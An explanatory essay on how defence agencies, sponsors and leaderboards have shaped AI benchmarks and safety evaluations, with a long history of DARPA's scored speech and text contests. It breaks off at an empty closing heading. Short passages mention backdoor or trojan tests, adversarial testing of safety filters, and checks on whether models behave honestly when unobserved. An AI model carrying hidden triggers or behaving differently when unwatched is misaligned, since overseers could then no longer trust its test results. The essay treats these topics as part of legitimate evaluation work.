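# Defence funding, leaderboards and the choice of AI safety evaluations

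## What are benchmarks and safety evaluations, and who pays for them?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed task with test data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause harm or tends to cause it, or whether a safeguard works. Both cost money because somebody has to write the questions, check the answers and run the systems, and whoever pays usually has some say in what the test covers. From the mid-1980s, US defence agencies funded much research on speech and language through the common task method, in which all teams compete for the best score on the same task and data. The practice later spread to most of machine learning. Defence and intelligence agencies now also fund some AI safety tests.

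### Benchmarks, metrics and leaderboards

Suppose someone writes 100 reading-comprehension questions, each with one right answer, and gives them to two AI systems. System A gets 82 right and system B gets 76. The questions and their right answers are the test data. The metric is the rule that turns a system's answers into a score, in this case by counting the right ones. A public table that ranks the systems by score is a leaderboard.

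Whoever chooses a benchmark's metric decides whether it rewards guessing, and that can change which system ranks first. Suppose system A guesses whenever it is unsure and gets 82 of 100 questions right and 18 wrong, while system B gets 76 right and 4 wrong and leaves 20 blank. A ranks first if the metric counts only correct answers. If the metric also subtracts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for a blank, B ranks first, with 72 points to A's 64.

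Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, also require that a community of researchers adopt a dataset and metric as its shared way of comparing methods before they count as a benchmark. Getting a field to adopt a set of questions is harder than writing them, and money is one way to do it.

If the builders of system A had seen the questions in advance, they could have trained it on the answers, and its score of 82 would measure memory. Organisers therefore use hidden test data, which they keep from contestants at least until they have scored the systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out conditions under which a score on test data fairly estimates how a system would do on new questions of the same kind. The test data must be independent of the system, the questions must be independent random draws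 from a single population, and there must be enough of them.

The standard error of a system's score (roughly, how far luck in the draw of questions typically moves it) is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of questions it gets right and *n* is the number of questions. With 100 questions, that is about 4 points for each system. If their errors are unrelated, the standard error of the gap between them is nearly 6 points, about the size of the gap itself, so A's lead could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions, the same gap would have a standard error of about 0.6 points and would be hard to dismiss.

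Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI companies, customers, funders and an evaluator, and compared public benchmarks with private ones. In the simulation, keeping test data private narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than a forecast, which seems right since they set many of its rules by hand.

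A large hidden test can show very precisely how a system does on similar questions, but still leave open whether those questions capture "reading comprehension". This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Raji and colleagues examine two famous benchmarks, ImageNet (a huge collection of labelled photographs) and GLUE (a set of English-language tasks), which researchers came to treat as measures of general visual or linguistic ability. They argue that no finite dataset can stand for an ability that broad. But Freiesleben and Zezulka think a score can support a broad conclusion if researchers spell out the extra assumptions it needs and produce evidence for them.

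### How safety evaluations differ

A high score on a safety evaluation may be bad news. If the 100 questions are about breaking into computer networks, system A's score of 82 makes it the more worrying of the two. The incentives also differ, because a team in an ordinary contest will try everything it can to raise its score, while a company testing its own product for a dangerous skill has little commercial reason to look for the one phrasing that reveals it. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the skill.

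Many safety evaluations also look for rare failures, which an average hides. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every thousand conversations. A test of 100 conversations will miss the fault about nine times in ten, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.90. Testers need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet if the public has a million conversations with the chatbot each day, the fault will occur about a thousand times.

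When testing a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, the tester plays the attacker. Attackers look for the requests the safeguard handles worst and reuse them, so these tests deliberately omit the random sampling that makes an ordinary benchmark score meaningful. A filter that stopped 98% of attacks in a test may offer little protection if the other 2% are easy to repeat.

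The main kinds of safety evaluation are these:

- Dangerous capabilities: does the system have skills that could do serious harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or copying itself to other computers?
- Resistance to misuse: do its refusals and filters hold up against a user who is determined to get harmful help?
- Robustness: does it still behave properly when its inputs are unusual, or when someone has tampered with its inputs or its training? Tests for a backdoor, or trojan (behaviour hidden in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present), belong here.
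- Honesty and loyalty to instructions: does it tell the truth and keep to what its developers and users asked for, including when it appears that nobody is checking?
- Bias and everyday harms: does it treat some groups of people worse than others, or give ordinary users bad advice?

Tests of a model's skill and tests of its safeguards can overlap. A test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack can measure either or both, depending on whether the testers switch the safeguards off first.

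### Who pays

A sponsor is whoever pays for an evaluation or makes it a condition of a grant, purchase or approval. Sponsors of AI safety evaluations include philanthropic foundations, governments and the AI companies themselves, which play a large part. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That is an overstatement, because government bodies in the US and Britain also test models, though they depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. Dave and colleagues note that even third-party evaluators (organisations that test AI systems they did not build) may face a conflict of interest when the developer pays them.

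A government-sponsored evaluation counts as defence-sponsored if a defence department or an intelligence agency pays for it or requires it. Two American research funders, DARPA and IARPA, are defence sponsors in this sense. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the research agency of the US Defense Department (now the Department of War). The government created it in response to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik. Its 2026 budget, which covers all its research, is $4.3 billion. IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, was created in 2007 and does a similar job for the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Our mission*, those agencies wanted the kind of advantage that DARPA had long given the military.

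The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. A test it runs for a defence agency is defence-sponsored, even though NIST itself remains civilian.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a civilian centre within NIST that tests AI companies' models under voluntary agreements. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. On 29 September 2026, an executive order made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*), and the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name CAISI is still more familiar and appears on the centre's assessments of particular models.

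CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but its mandate includes national security work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it runs unclassified tests of capabilities that threaten national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also checks foreign models for backdoors and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluation methods. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report by The Information, said the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. CAISI is still not a defence agency, and its work shows that a test can be concerned with security without being paid for by the military.

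Britain's AI Security Institute is also a civilian research organisation, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before and after release. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's funding. The British institute has security connections too. Its interim director was formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its partners include the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

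The institute's published examples of its research include cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), autonomy and AI's influence on people's views, but not bias. In a statement to the UK Parliament, a minister said that deciding what counts as bias or discrimination is not the focus of the institute's work, and that the department deals with those subjects through other programmes. A gap in one body's list may therefore reflect a division of labour, which can be confirmed only by checking what neighbouring bodies do.

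### Three ways to shape a test

The most direct method is to tie research grants to a score. The sponsor picks a problem, a dataset and a metric, funds several teams, and uses the results to decide who gets more money. DARPA is well suited to this because its programme managers define their own programmes and set the direction for the researchers they fund. It also runs open challenges with prizes of up to $10 million, which can attract people without grants. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, benchmarking in machine learning started as a tool for funding decisions and only later became the field's general method of judging its own work. A researcher who needs the grant will work on whatever raises the score, and may train students who continue that work after the grant ends.

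Purchasing rules influence sellers instead. If a buyer will consider only products that reach a certain score on a test, anyone who wants the contract has to prepare for that test. This practice is older than machine-learning benchmarks. Raji and colleagues point out that "benchmark" programs were first used to choose between computers, and that by 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of mock software to compare machines before buying them. A legal condition of approval has much the same effect, except that a firm cannot escape it by giving up one customer. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires the makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them under standardised protocols. A purchasing rule can also affect what other customers get. If a company sells one model to both the army and the public, it may well build the whole product around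 the army's test.

A government body can also do the testing itself. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its predecessor had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's newer scheme, the AI Technology Evaluation, will grade models on data exclusive to it, according to Kelley (2026), *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. This route needs no contest or research community. The government body chooses the questions, holds the test data and, unless an agreement or a law provides otherwise, can decide how much of the results to publish.

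Because of that last power, we need to ask whether defence money changes which results get published, as well as which AI safety tests get built. It could do one without the other. An agency might pay only for backdoor tests but publish every result, or it might test for everything and withhold the embarrassing findings. Other funders could pay for tests the first agency left out, but they could not easily make up for the second agency's withheld findings, since they would not know what was missing.

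A yes to either question would not by itself show harm. Sponsors may pay for useful tests that nobody else would have built, and some findings, such as working instructions for bypassing a safeguard, are dangerous to publish. Distortion is a narrower charge. It means that a sponsor has shifted what people study or publish in a way that leaves important questions worse answered than they would otherwise have been. Leaderboards do not show this, because they do not record what would have happened without the sponsor.

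## How did US defence agencies come to fund language research through scored contests?

In the 1960s, before it turned to contests, DARPA (then called ARPA) gave large grants to a few universities and asked for little in return. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its early computing work, believed in funding people instead of projects. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on interviews and archives, describe a $2.2 million grant to MIT in 1963. Similar sums then went each year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

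ARPA's grantees also helped to plan how the agency would spend its money. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, remembered 20 or 30 grantees meeting for a few days to talk science and help agency staff plan the next year or two of projects. When researchers explained the military value of their work poorly, the staff wrote that part of the proposal for them. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the research, so when a grantee gave a talk they watched how the other grantees reacted. The grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing one another in front of the manager.

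US defence agencies paid for much of early AI research. But outsiders had little evidence of whether a project was working beyond the word of people who depended on the same grants.

### Pierce's attack on language research

John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories, had supervised the team that developed the transistor, and funders listened to him. In 1966 he chaired ALPAC, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which reviewed machine translation for the National Academy of Sciences. According to *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), the committee thought the country had enough human translators to meet demand. It also found that people who read machine translations took longer and understood less, and that translating by machine and then correcting the output cost more than having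 a human translate the text directly.

The US government largely stopped funding machine translation for more than a decade. Liberman points out in *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the speech researcher, that ALPAC had still recommended basic research in computational linguistics and compared the field's promise to that of particle physics.

Three years later Pierce criticised speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He also had a serious complaint about method. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because, he thought, a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from it.

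The letter scared many people away from the field, but it cannot fully explain why DARPA's funding dried up, because in 1971 the agency started a five-year project on speech understanding. The project had clear goals, but its results were disappointing. *ARPA's Deep Pockets* (Language Industry Monitor, 1993) cites an industry analyst who noted that the project's most successful system, the work of two Carnegie Mellon students, had virtually no linguistic capabilities. DARPA then stayed out of speech research for about ten years.

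### The terms on which the money came back

By the early 1980s DARPA had to promise more specific results to get money for computing research. Koch and Peterson put the cost of its planned Strategic Computing programme at $1 billion and link the programme to fears of a Japanese lead in computing. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement over how to win support for it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, thought it foolish to name the applications in advance, since nobody could predict how the technology would develop. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, was willing to name them, and he won Washington's support.

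A list of applications told politicians what the money was for, but it did not tell them whether a speech recogniser was any better than last year's. DARPA's answer was the common task method. Liberman (2018), in *Language resources, intelligence, and community*, and Cieri and colleagues describe a cycle that goes roughly like this:

1. A DARPA programme manager chooses a task, consults researchers about the details and publishes a plan that fixes the rules and the metric.
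2. Contractors or government staff collect the data and prepare the right answers.
3. NIST writes the scoring software and publishes it at the start, so that teams can score themselves at home as often as they like.
4. The teams train their systems on the shared data. NIST keeps back the final test data until the official evaluation, when each team runs its system on it and NIST scores the output.
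5. Everyone meets at a workshop, where the teams have to explain their methods to the sponsor and to their rivals. They also discuss the data and the metric, and then the cycle starts again.

The workshops mattered as much as the scores. In *Evaluation Driven Research* (1996), Prange, a Defense Department official, describes how his colleagues copied the method for text. He says that usually one team would report a technique that worked, and by the next workshop several others would have built it into their own systems. The workshops partly answered Pierce's complaint, since even a team that did badly had to explain what it had tried.

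By the 1990s, the programmes generally did not award grants to contest winners, although Koch and Peterson write that the winner would get the grant. In Prange's scheme, the government fully funded a core group of institutions over several years and encouraged others to join, sometimes with a little money. But sponsors did use the scores to track their return on investment and make decisions about the programme.

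Collecting the data was slow and expensive, and whoever did it decided much of what the test measured. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes one early collection, TIMIT, which DARPA funded through its 1986 speech programme. It holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, each reading ten sentences. Most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 92% were white. Hiding the test data doesn't correct for a narrow sample like this, because a system can do well on hidden recordings from the same sort of people it was trained on and still fail with everyone else.

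### How to score a transcript

The standard metric in speech recognition is the word error rate. The scoring software lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, called the reference, and counts the fewest changes that would account for the differences:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a traveller says "show me all the morning flights from Boston to Denver", which is ten words. The system transcribes this as "show me all morning flights from Austin to Denver please". It has left out "the" (a deletion), turned "Boston" into "Austin" (a substitution) and added "please" (an insertion). Its word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. A system that adds enough words can have an error rate above 100%.

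All three mistakes count equally, though only one would send the traveller to the wrong airport. Suppose a second system's only mistake is writing "Austin" for "Boston", and a third gets the city right but drops "me" and "the". The second has an error rate of 10% and the third 20%, but only the third would find the right flights. Koch and Peterson note that people at the time knew the metric was crude, and that it did not reflect a word's meaning or its importance in the sentence.

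The metric still had practical advantages. A computer could calculate it in moments, and an official who knew nothing about phonetics could see whether it had gone down. Prange thought a good set of metrics had to serve government sponsors, researchers and the analysts who would eventually use the technology. He also warned against measuring the wrong thing, using the old story of the man who looks for his lost watch under a street lamp because the light is better there. Whatever the sponsor measures will get more attention, Prange wrote, and this is "devastating" if the real problem lies elsewhere. So the danger of choosing the wrong metric was familiar inside the Defense Department by the mid-1990s.

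### The first speech contests

The 1987 contest had two entrants. Texas Instruments recorded the speech, and the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, gave both teams a large part of it for training. The teams received the test material in the last week of February, in time for a meeting in March.

Carnegie Mellon's team, under Raj Reddy, had a system based on rules that experts wrote from their knowledge of speech and language. BBN, a research company, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a chain of hidden states corresponding roughly to the sounds in a word. The model learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and what each tends to sound like. It then searches for the words that best fit the audio.

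According to Koch and Peterson, BBN's system won narrowly, to everyone's surprise. That win could have been luck, but in 1988, when five more teams took part, the statistical system beat the rule-based one decisively. John Makhoul, a lead scientist at BBN, recalled that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". He helped build the winning system, so he is not a neutral witness. But the appeal of scored contests was that the results did not depend on anyone's opinion of the theory behind a system. The contest measured only how well the systems transcribed words, so it could not settle which approach would be better at working out what a speaker meant.

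### Who thought of it?

Accounts differ on who introduced the method. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, who in 1985 proposed a competition on unseen data as a quick way to measure the return on the agency's money. They say Charles Wayne, newly arrived from the National Security Agency, saw the idea's potential and organised the 1987 contest. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, leave Sears out and say that Wayne introduced the method in 1986. *Datasets* also credits Wayne.

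Liberman's obituary traces the method further back, to Fred Jelinek's speech group at IBM. Jelinek joined IBM in 1972, and his group compared algorithms on fixed training and test sets with automatic metrics. Liberman writes that Wayne "adopted" this idea in 1986. He adds that some of DARPA's efforts grew out of Jelinek's attempts, from the mid-1980s, to cut costs by sharing dictionaries and text collections with outsiders. Yet in a later abstract, *From Human Language Technology to Human Language Science*, Liberman says that DARPA invented the method.

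It is also unclear when Wayne joined DARPA. Prange attended planning meetings in 1989 and 1990 under the agency's manager for speech and text, who was almost certainly Wayne, and remembered that this manager had been there for only slightly more than a year. An encyclopedia entry, *Charles Lynn Wayne*, also says Wayne joined in 1988. If they are right, somebody else must have run the first contest. People in DARPA's speech programme were circulating test plans before the 1987 contest, including a draft from December 1985, and Baumann's *Speech Recognition* (1986) collects the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held in February 1986. These documents suggest an early start, which fits Sears better than Wayne, although Wayne may well deserve the credit for turning a contest into a lasting programme.

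Parts of the method are older than any of these candidates. Historical slides from the Saras Institute list quantitative evaluation in ARPA's speech project of the 1970s and in a NATO research group in 1980. Orr and Kang describe an earlier case from Bell Labs, where two researchers collected hand-printed letters and digits from 50 people around 1960 and later shared them with other laboratories. One outside researcher trained a system on the characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on those from the other ten. This was probably the first recorded use of separate training and test data in the field.

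Jelinek's group had compared algorithms inside a single company. DARPA's programme added a sponsor and had research groups compete with one another. DARPA chose the task and funded most of the contestants, and an outside body scored them.

### From speech to text

In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (1991), Wayne wrote that DARPA was investing to secure "key technology needed by the Department of Defense". The agency wanted components that others could quickly adapt to particular jobs, and to demonstrate them in limited prototypes. The plans also included some basic research. Wayne listed ten funded groups working on spoken language and eight on written language, and noted that AT&T took part in the speech tests without being paid.

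The Message Understanding Conferences (MUCs), which DARPA funded from 1987 to 1998, show the military need most clearly. *MUCking In, or Fifty Years in Information Extraction* (Grishman, 2025) gives a participant's history. Grishman worked at New York University with Naomi Sager, who wanted computers to extract useful facts from hospital discharge summaries. The Navy's research laboratory noticed that its equipment failure reports were similar, since both kinds of document describe in clipped language what failed and what was done about it. Sager continued the medical work with funding from the National Science Foundation and the Library of Medicine, while Grishman's side of the work became a separate group set up for DARPA's programme.

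At the first MUC, six groups tried their systems on a dozen Navy messages about ship sightings and engagements, with no set task and no scoring. At the second, in 1989, systems had to fill in a template, a form with ten slots for such things as the type of event, who did it, where and when. A Navy centre ran the evaluations and compared each system's forms with an answer key prepared by hand.

The conferences used two metrics. Recall is the share of the facts in the answer key that the system found. Precision is the share of the system's answers that were right. If the key holds 20 facts and a system gives 15 answers, of which 12 are right, its recall is 12/20, or 60%, and its precision is 12/15, or 80%. A system can raise its precision by giving only the answers most likely to be right, but its recall will fall. An analyst who must not miss an attack would care more about recall, while one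 with no time to check false reports would care more about precision.

In 1991 the conference moved from Navy messages to news reports of terrorism in Central and South America. The reports came from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which monitored foreign media for the US government. The template grew to 18 slots, and systems now had to tell relevant reports from irrelevant ones. Teams needed an average of one person-year to adapt their software. The 1993 conference was harder still, covering business joint ventures and microchip manufacture in English and Japanese. The joint venture task alone had 47 slots and more than 40 pages of instructions.

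Grishman recalls that this complexity led DARPA to call a meeting in December 1993 to rethink the tasks. DARPA's representatives and contractors wanted immediately useful components, and systems that a team could adapt to a new subject in weeks. One result was a separate test of "named entity recognition", finding the names of people, organisations and places in a text. Here the participants helped to redesign the contest, though DARPA was paying for the programme.

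In the Air Travel Information System, or ATIS, people asked spoken questions about flights, and the system had to find the answers in a database taken from the *Official Airline Guide*. The organisers collected the speech by having volunteers talk to a simulated system operated by a person. Evaluators scored speech recognition by word error rate and understanding by whether the system produced the right answer. Language Industry Monitor called ATIS a "pseudo-application" because DARPA had no plans to sell airline tickets. Flights were a convenient civilian stand-in for the programme's broader mandate, which was to give the government voice access to databases and voice control of other systems.

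It was unclear whether skill at booking flights would carry over to other tasks. Madeleine Bates of BBN said that much of the work behind the best ATIS systems was hand tooling that researchers could not reuse for a new application. Outsiders still wanted to take part, and by the end of 1993 there were volunteers from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, according to *Benchmark tests for the ARPA spoken language program*.

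TIPSTER began with government researchers who envied the speech programme. In the summer of 1989, Prange recalls, they started to plan something similar for the linguists and analysts in their own agencies, who had to deal with large amounts of text. They chose to work on finding the right documents and extracting facts from them. Three agencies provided most of the money, and Congress's Dual Use Technology Program added more than $5 million in 1992. One early product was a prototype for the Drug Enforcement Administration.

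The planners wanted to get away from the narrow military subjects of earlier work. They thought existing extraction systems handled little except stylised English messages and failed on unfamiliar words. TIPSTER therefore used newspaper-style articles and required every team to work in Japanese as well as English. The sponsors badly underestimated how long the data would take to prepare, and a few government researchers were still finishing it after the teams had started work.

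The Text Retrieval Conference, or TREC, was TIPSTER's public companion. NIST, a civilian agency, ran it from 1992, although it had grown out of a defence and intelligence programme. It began with two tasks of 50 test cases each. In ad hoc retrieval, a system searched an existing collection for documents that answered a new question. In routing, the question stayed the same and the system had to pick out relevant documents as new ones came in, which is close to an intelligence analyst's daily work.

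TREC's systems returned documents in order of likely relevance, and evaluators again used precision and recall. The collection soon held over a million documents, too many for assessors to read, so they judged only a pool of the documents that the competing systems had ranked highest. As a result, a later system might get no credit for a relevant document that no earlier system had found.

### Why researchers put up with it

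Many researchers disliked the constant testing. Liberman wrote in an obituary that it made them feel they were back in kindergarten. In a 2018 talk he compared it to first grade, because the sponsor dictated the work and then kept testing them on it. At a DARPA workshop in 1992, an audience member worried that frequent evaluations encouraged researchers to "hug the shore" instead of trying risky long-term work. Remko Scha, a professor in Amsterdam who had worked at BBN, praised ARPA for making people back up their claims but suggested that it now leave the groups alone for five years or so.

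Sceptics on the funding side, too, agreed with Pierce and said that you could not turn water into gasoline, whatever you measured. The scores were meant to win them over. Orr and Kang argue that funders no longer had to rely on engineers' own accounts of their progress, and that researchers gained a clear target to meet to keep their funding. The grantees' code of silence was of little use once NIST was scoring everyone's output.

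*Emerging trends* (Church, 2017), a tribute to Wayne, goes further and says that no other sort of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. If so, the contests could hardly have displaced better research, because the alternative was no programme at all. But the claim looks a little too strong. According to Grishman, DARPA put substantial money into language processing in 1984, a year before Sears's proposal, and Language Industry Monitor also dates the return of funding to 1984. Sager was also getting money from civilian agencies for work on medical language without joining the contests.

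Church's claim is more convincing about how the field kept its funding than about how it first got it. DARPA had funded speech research in the 1970s and then abandoned it. In the new programme, managers could show their superiors a chart of falling error rates every year. Liberman thinks this justified steady funding for decades, even when the field had no successful product.

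## What did the contests change in language research?

In 1990 few people who worked on computers and language tested their systems against anyone else's. *NLG Evaluation* (2026), a survey of how researchers judge computer-generated text, found no structured quantitative tests in the 25 papers from that year's international conference on the subject. One paper argued that merging two kinds of grammar dealt better with words that depend on each other across a long sentence, but gave no numbers. Speech researchers, however, were already comparing systems by score.

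Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s and nearly all did ten years later. Church and Liberman (2021) report in *The Future of Computational Linguistics* that very few papers at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society, were statistical in 1990, but nearly all were by 2000.

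The move to scoring and the move to statistical methods were separate changes. A researcher can score a system built from hand-written rules, and can publish a statistical model without comparing it with its rivals, as IBM's team largely did in its 1990 paper on statistical translation. DARPA's contests made everyone accept a score but let teams choose their methods. So the contests could have caused the move to scoring directly, but could have caused the move to statistical methods only if statistical systems kept winning or if the choice of tasks favoured them.

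### Who came and who stayed

Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, traced what people in the field worked on from 1980 to 2008. Their collection held around 13,000 papers by about 11,000 authors, and they dropped the few from before 1980. They sorted the papers into 100 topics with a topic model, which finds sets of words that tend to occur together. Two senior researchers named the topics and discarded 27 that had no real subject, such as lists of pronouns, which left 73. A paper belonged to a topic if the model attributed at least a tenth of it to that topic, and its authors counted as working on the topic in the year it was published.

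For each year, Anderson and his colleagues counted the people who worked on each pair of topics. The years 1990 and 1991 would look alike if, in both, many people published on speech recognition as well as flight enquiries and hardly anyone combined speech with grammatical theory. They correlated every pair of years and grouped the most similar ones, which gave four periods: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. The years from 1995 to 2001 did not closely resemble any others, or even one another, so the researchers treat them as a transition.

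The researchers call 1989–1994 the "government" period because it coincides with the Message Understanding Conferences, the ATIS flight tests and DARPA's workshops on speech and language. They did not use funding in the calculation, which makes the match more impressive. The period matches the DARPA workshops exactly, but the speech contests began in 1987 and the Message Understanding Conferences ran until 1998. The ACL's online archive now includes the workshop proceedings. If the researchers' copy did too, the "government" period may partly reflect the start and end of that one series of publications.

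To measure how many people stayed in the field, Anderson and colleagues compared the authors in each three-year stretch with those in the next:

overlap = authors who published in both stretches / authors who published in either

If 100 people publish in the first stretch, 100 in the second and 50 in both, the overlap is 50 out of 150 people, or 33%. The researchers call this retention, but it can fall when people join as well as when they leave. If all 100 stayed and another 100 joined them, the overlap would be 100 out of 200, or 50%.

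Among authors with at least ten papers, the overlap jumped when the contest period began and dropped when it ended. It then levelled off above its 1980s level, and after 2002 it rose to its highest point yet. The trend was similar when the researchers included less prolific authors.

They also checked whether the drop came from people leaving. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the collection in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. After the contests, 16 of these never published at the ACL's conferences again. The other nine stayed, mainly by moving from speech towards text. The 16 may have continued doing research, since speech had its own conferences. It is hard to tell whether 16 out of 25 is a high rate of departure without the same count for the 25 authors who did not work on speech.

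Anderson and his colleagues write in the body of the paper that the money "presumably" explains the jump in retention, but in the conclusion they say more confidently that the contests and workshops "caused" an influx of speech scientists. They had no funding records to test either claim. The claim about the influx is easier to believe, because DARPA strongly encouraged its grantees to come to the workshops, and nobody could attend a Message Understanding Conference without taking the test. The jump in retention is harder to interpret, because frequent workshops gave people more chances to publish, which would raise measured retention whatever they thought of the work.

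The researchers also conclude that government sponsorship had "a lasting positive effect on the field", because retention never fell back to its old level. I think this conclusion is too strong, because people can stay in a field even if its work is worse than it might have been.

When the ATIS tests and the workshops ended, the field largely stopped publishing on the contest topics. But some of the people from the Message Understanding Conferences moved into research on metrics and experimental methods, and others kept working on finding names in text. Researchers seem to have stayed interested in DARPA's chosen subjects for about as long as the funding lasted, but they kept the habit of measuring for much longer.

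### "Patient money"

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. They chose people who varied in seniority, employer and research area, and asked them to suggest others. About two-thirds were academics. A sample like this is useful for collecting explanations, but not for measuring how common each view is in the field.

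The older academics agreed that before benchmarks the field was small and centred on a few American institutions, and that DARPA gave out what one of them called "patient money", with no deliverables or statement of work. People judged a demonstration by whether it amazed them. The same interviewee said the performance metric was "Oh my God it does that?" Others remembered that everyone knew everyone, so a researcher's reputation could partly serve the purpose that scores serve now.

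The same interviewee blamed the change on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. The interviewee said that the agency paid for "stuff that just might be a breakthrough" before Tether, and afterwards wanted to see metrics every year. This is hard to reconcile with the yearly speech tests of the late 1980s, and other interviewees named Wayne and Sears as key figures. Both accounts may be right, because Wayne's contests covered speech and some work on text, and a researcher elsewhere in the field might not have felt the pressure until a later director applied it more widely. But the account of Tether's role relies on the memory of one person, who also made some of the study's sharpest complaints about present-day publishing.

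The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether the change was good. Some regretted that ideas had lost funding when they did not score well at once. Many others welcomed benchmarks, and one said comparing results "really brought people together to exchange ideas". Another thought measurement had helped the field drop techniques that people liked for their elegance but did not work very well. Many thought benchmarks were still necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly inadequate.

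Funders who didn't demand quick results also had favourites. Edward Feigenbaum, who received plenty of their money, admitted in an interview quoted by Koch and Peterson that students of a few famous researchers were "in", and called this "very political". A young researcher with a good idea but no famous supervisor might have preferred a contest.

### What the field gained

Before the contests, language researchers habitually promised more in each grant proposal than in the last. When the money ran out, they declared the old problems solved and moved on to harder ones. Church and Hestness compare this to a pyramid scheme. In 1988 Church was nervous about presenting a program that labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, because the field had already claimed to have solved the much harder problem of parsing whole sentences. To his surprise, the audience liked it, because they knew that the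 more ambitious systems did not really work and his modest one did.

Hidden test data makes this kind of bluff difficult, though a team can still exaggerate what its score means. Church and Hestness call the projects "glamour-and-deceit-proof", after Pierce's insult, but that description is too strong for leaderboards in general. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that undisclosed private testing has favoured a handful of companies on a modern leaderboard. DARPA's contests were better protected because NIST held the test data.

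Scores also weakened the field's factions. According to Church and Hestness, reviewers at ACL conferences used to give high marks to papers from their own school of thought and low marks to others. In information retrieval, the study of searching document collections, a paper with good numbers did well whichever school it came from. The early speech contests had a similar effect. BBN probably could not have won its argument with the linguists through discussion alone.

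The contests also sped up research. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour, because they could change one part of a system and see at once whether it helped. Machine translation researchers took this further. In 2002 researchers introduced BLEU, a metric that scores a translation by comparing it with several human ones, and a year later another researcher proposed tuning systems automatically to raise a score. Church and Hestness say that this worked remarkably well, despite the risk that the tuning would find bad translations that happened to score well.

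Some groups, including AT&T and the foreign volunteers in the flight tests, took part without DARPA funding. Mark Liberman's explanation, which Church and Hestness repeat, is that being part of the shared culture had become valuable in itself. Some of these groups may have wanted prestige or hoped for a grant later. Still, they spent their own money on a task they were free to ignore, which counts against the idea that researchers put up with the contests only because they were paid to.

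### What it may have lost

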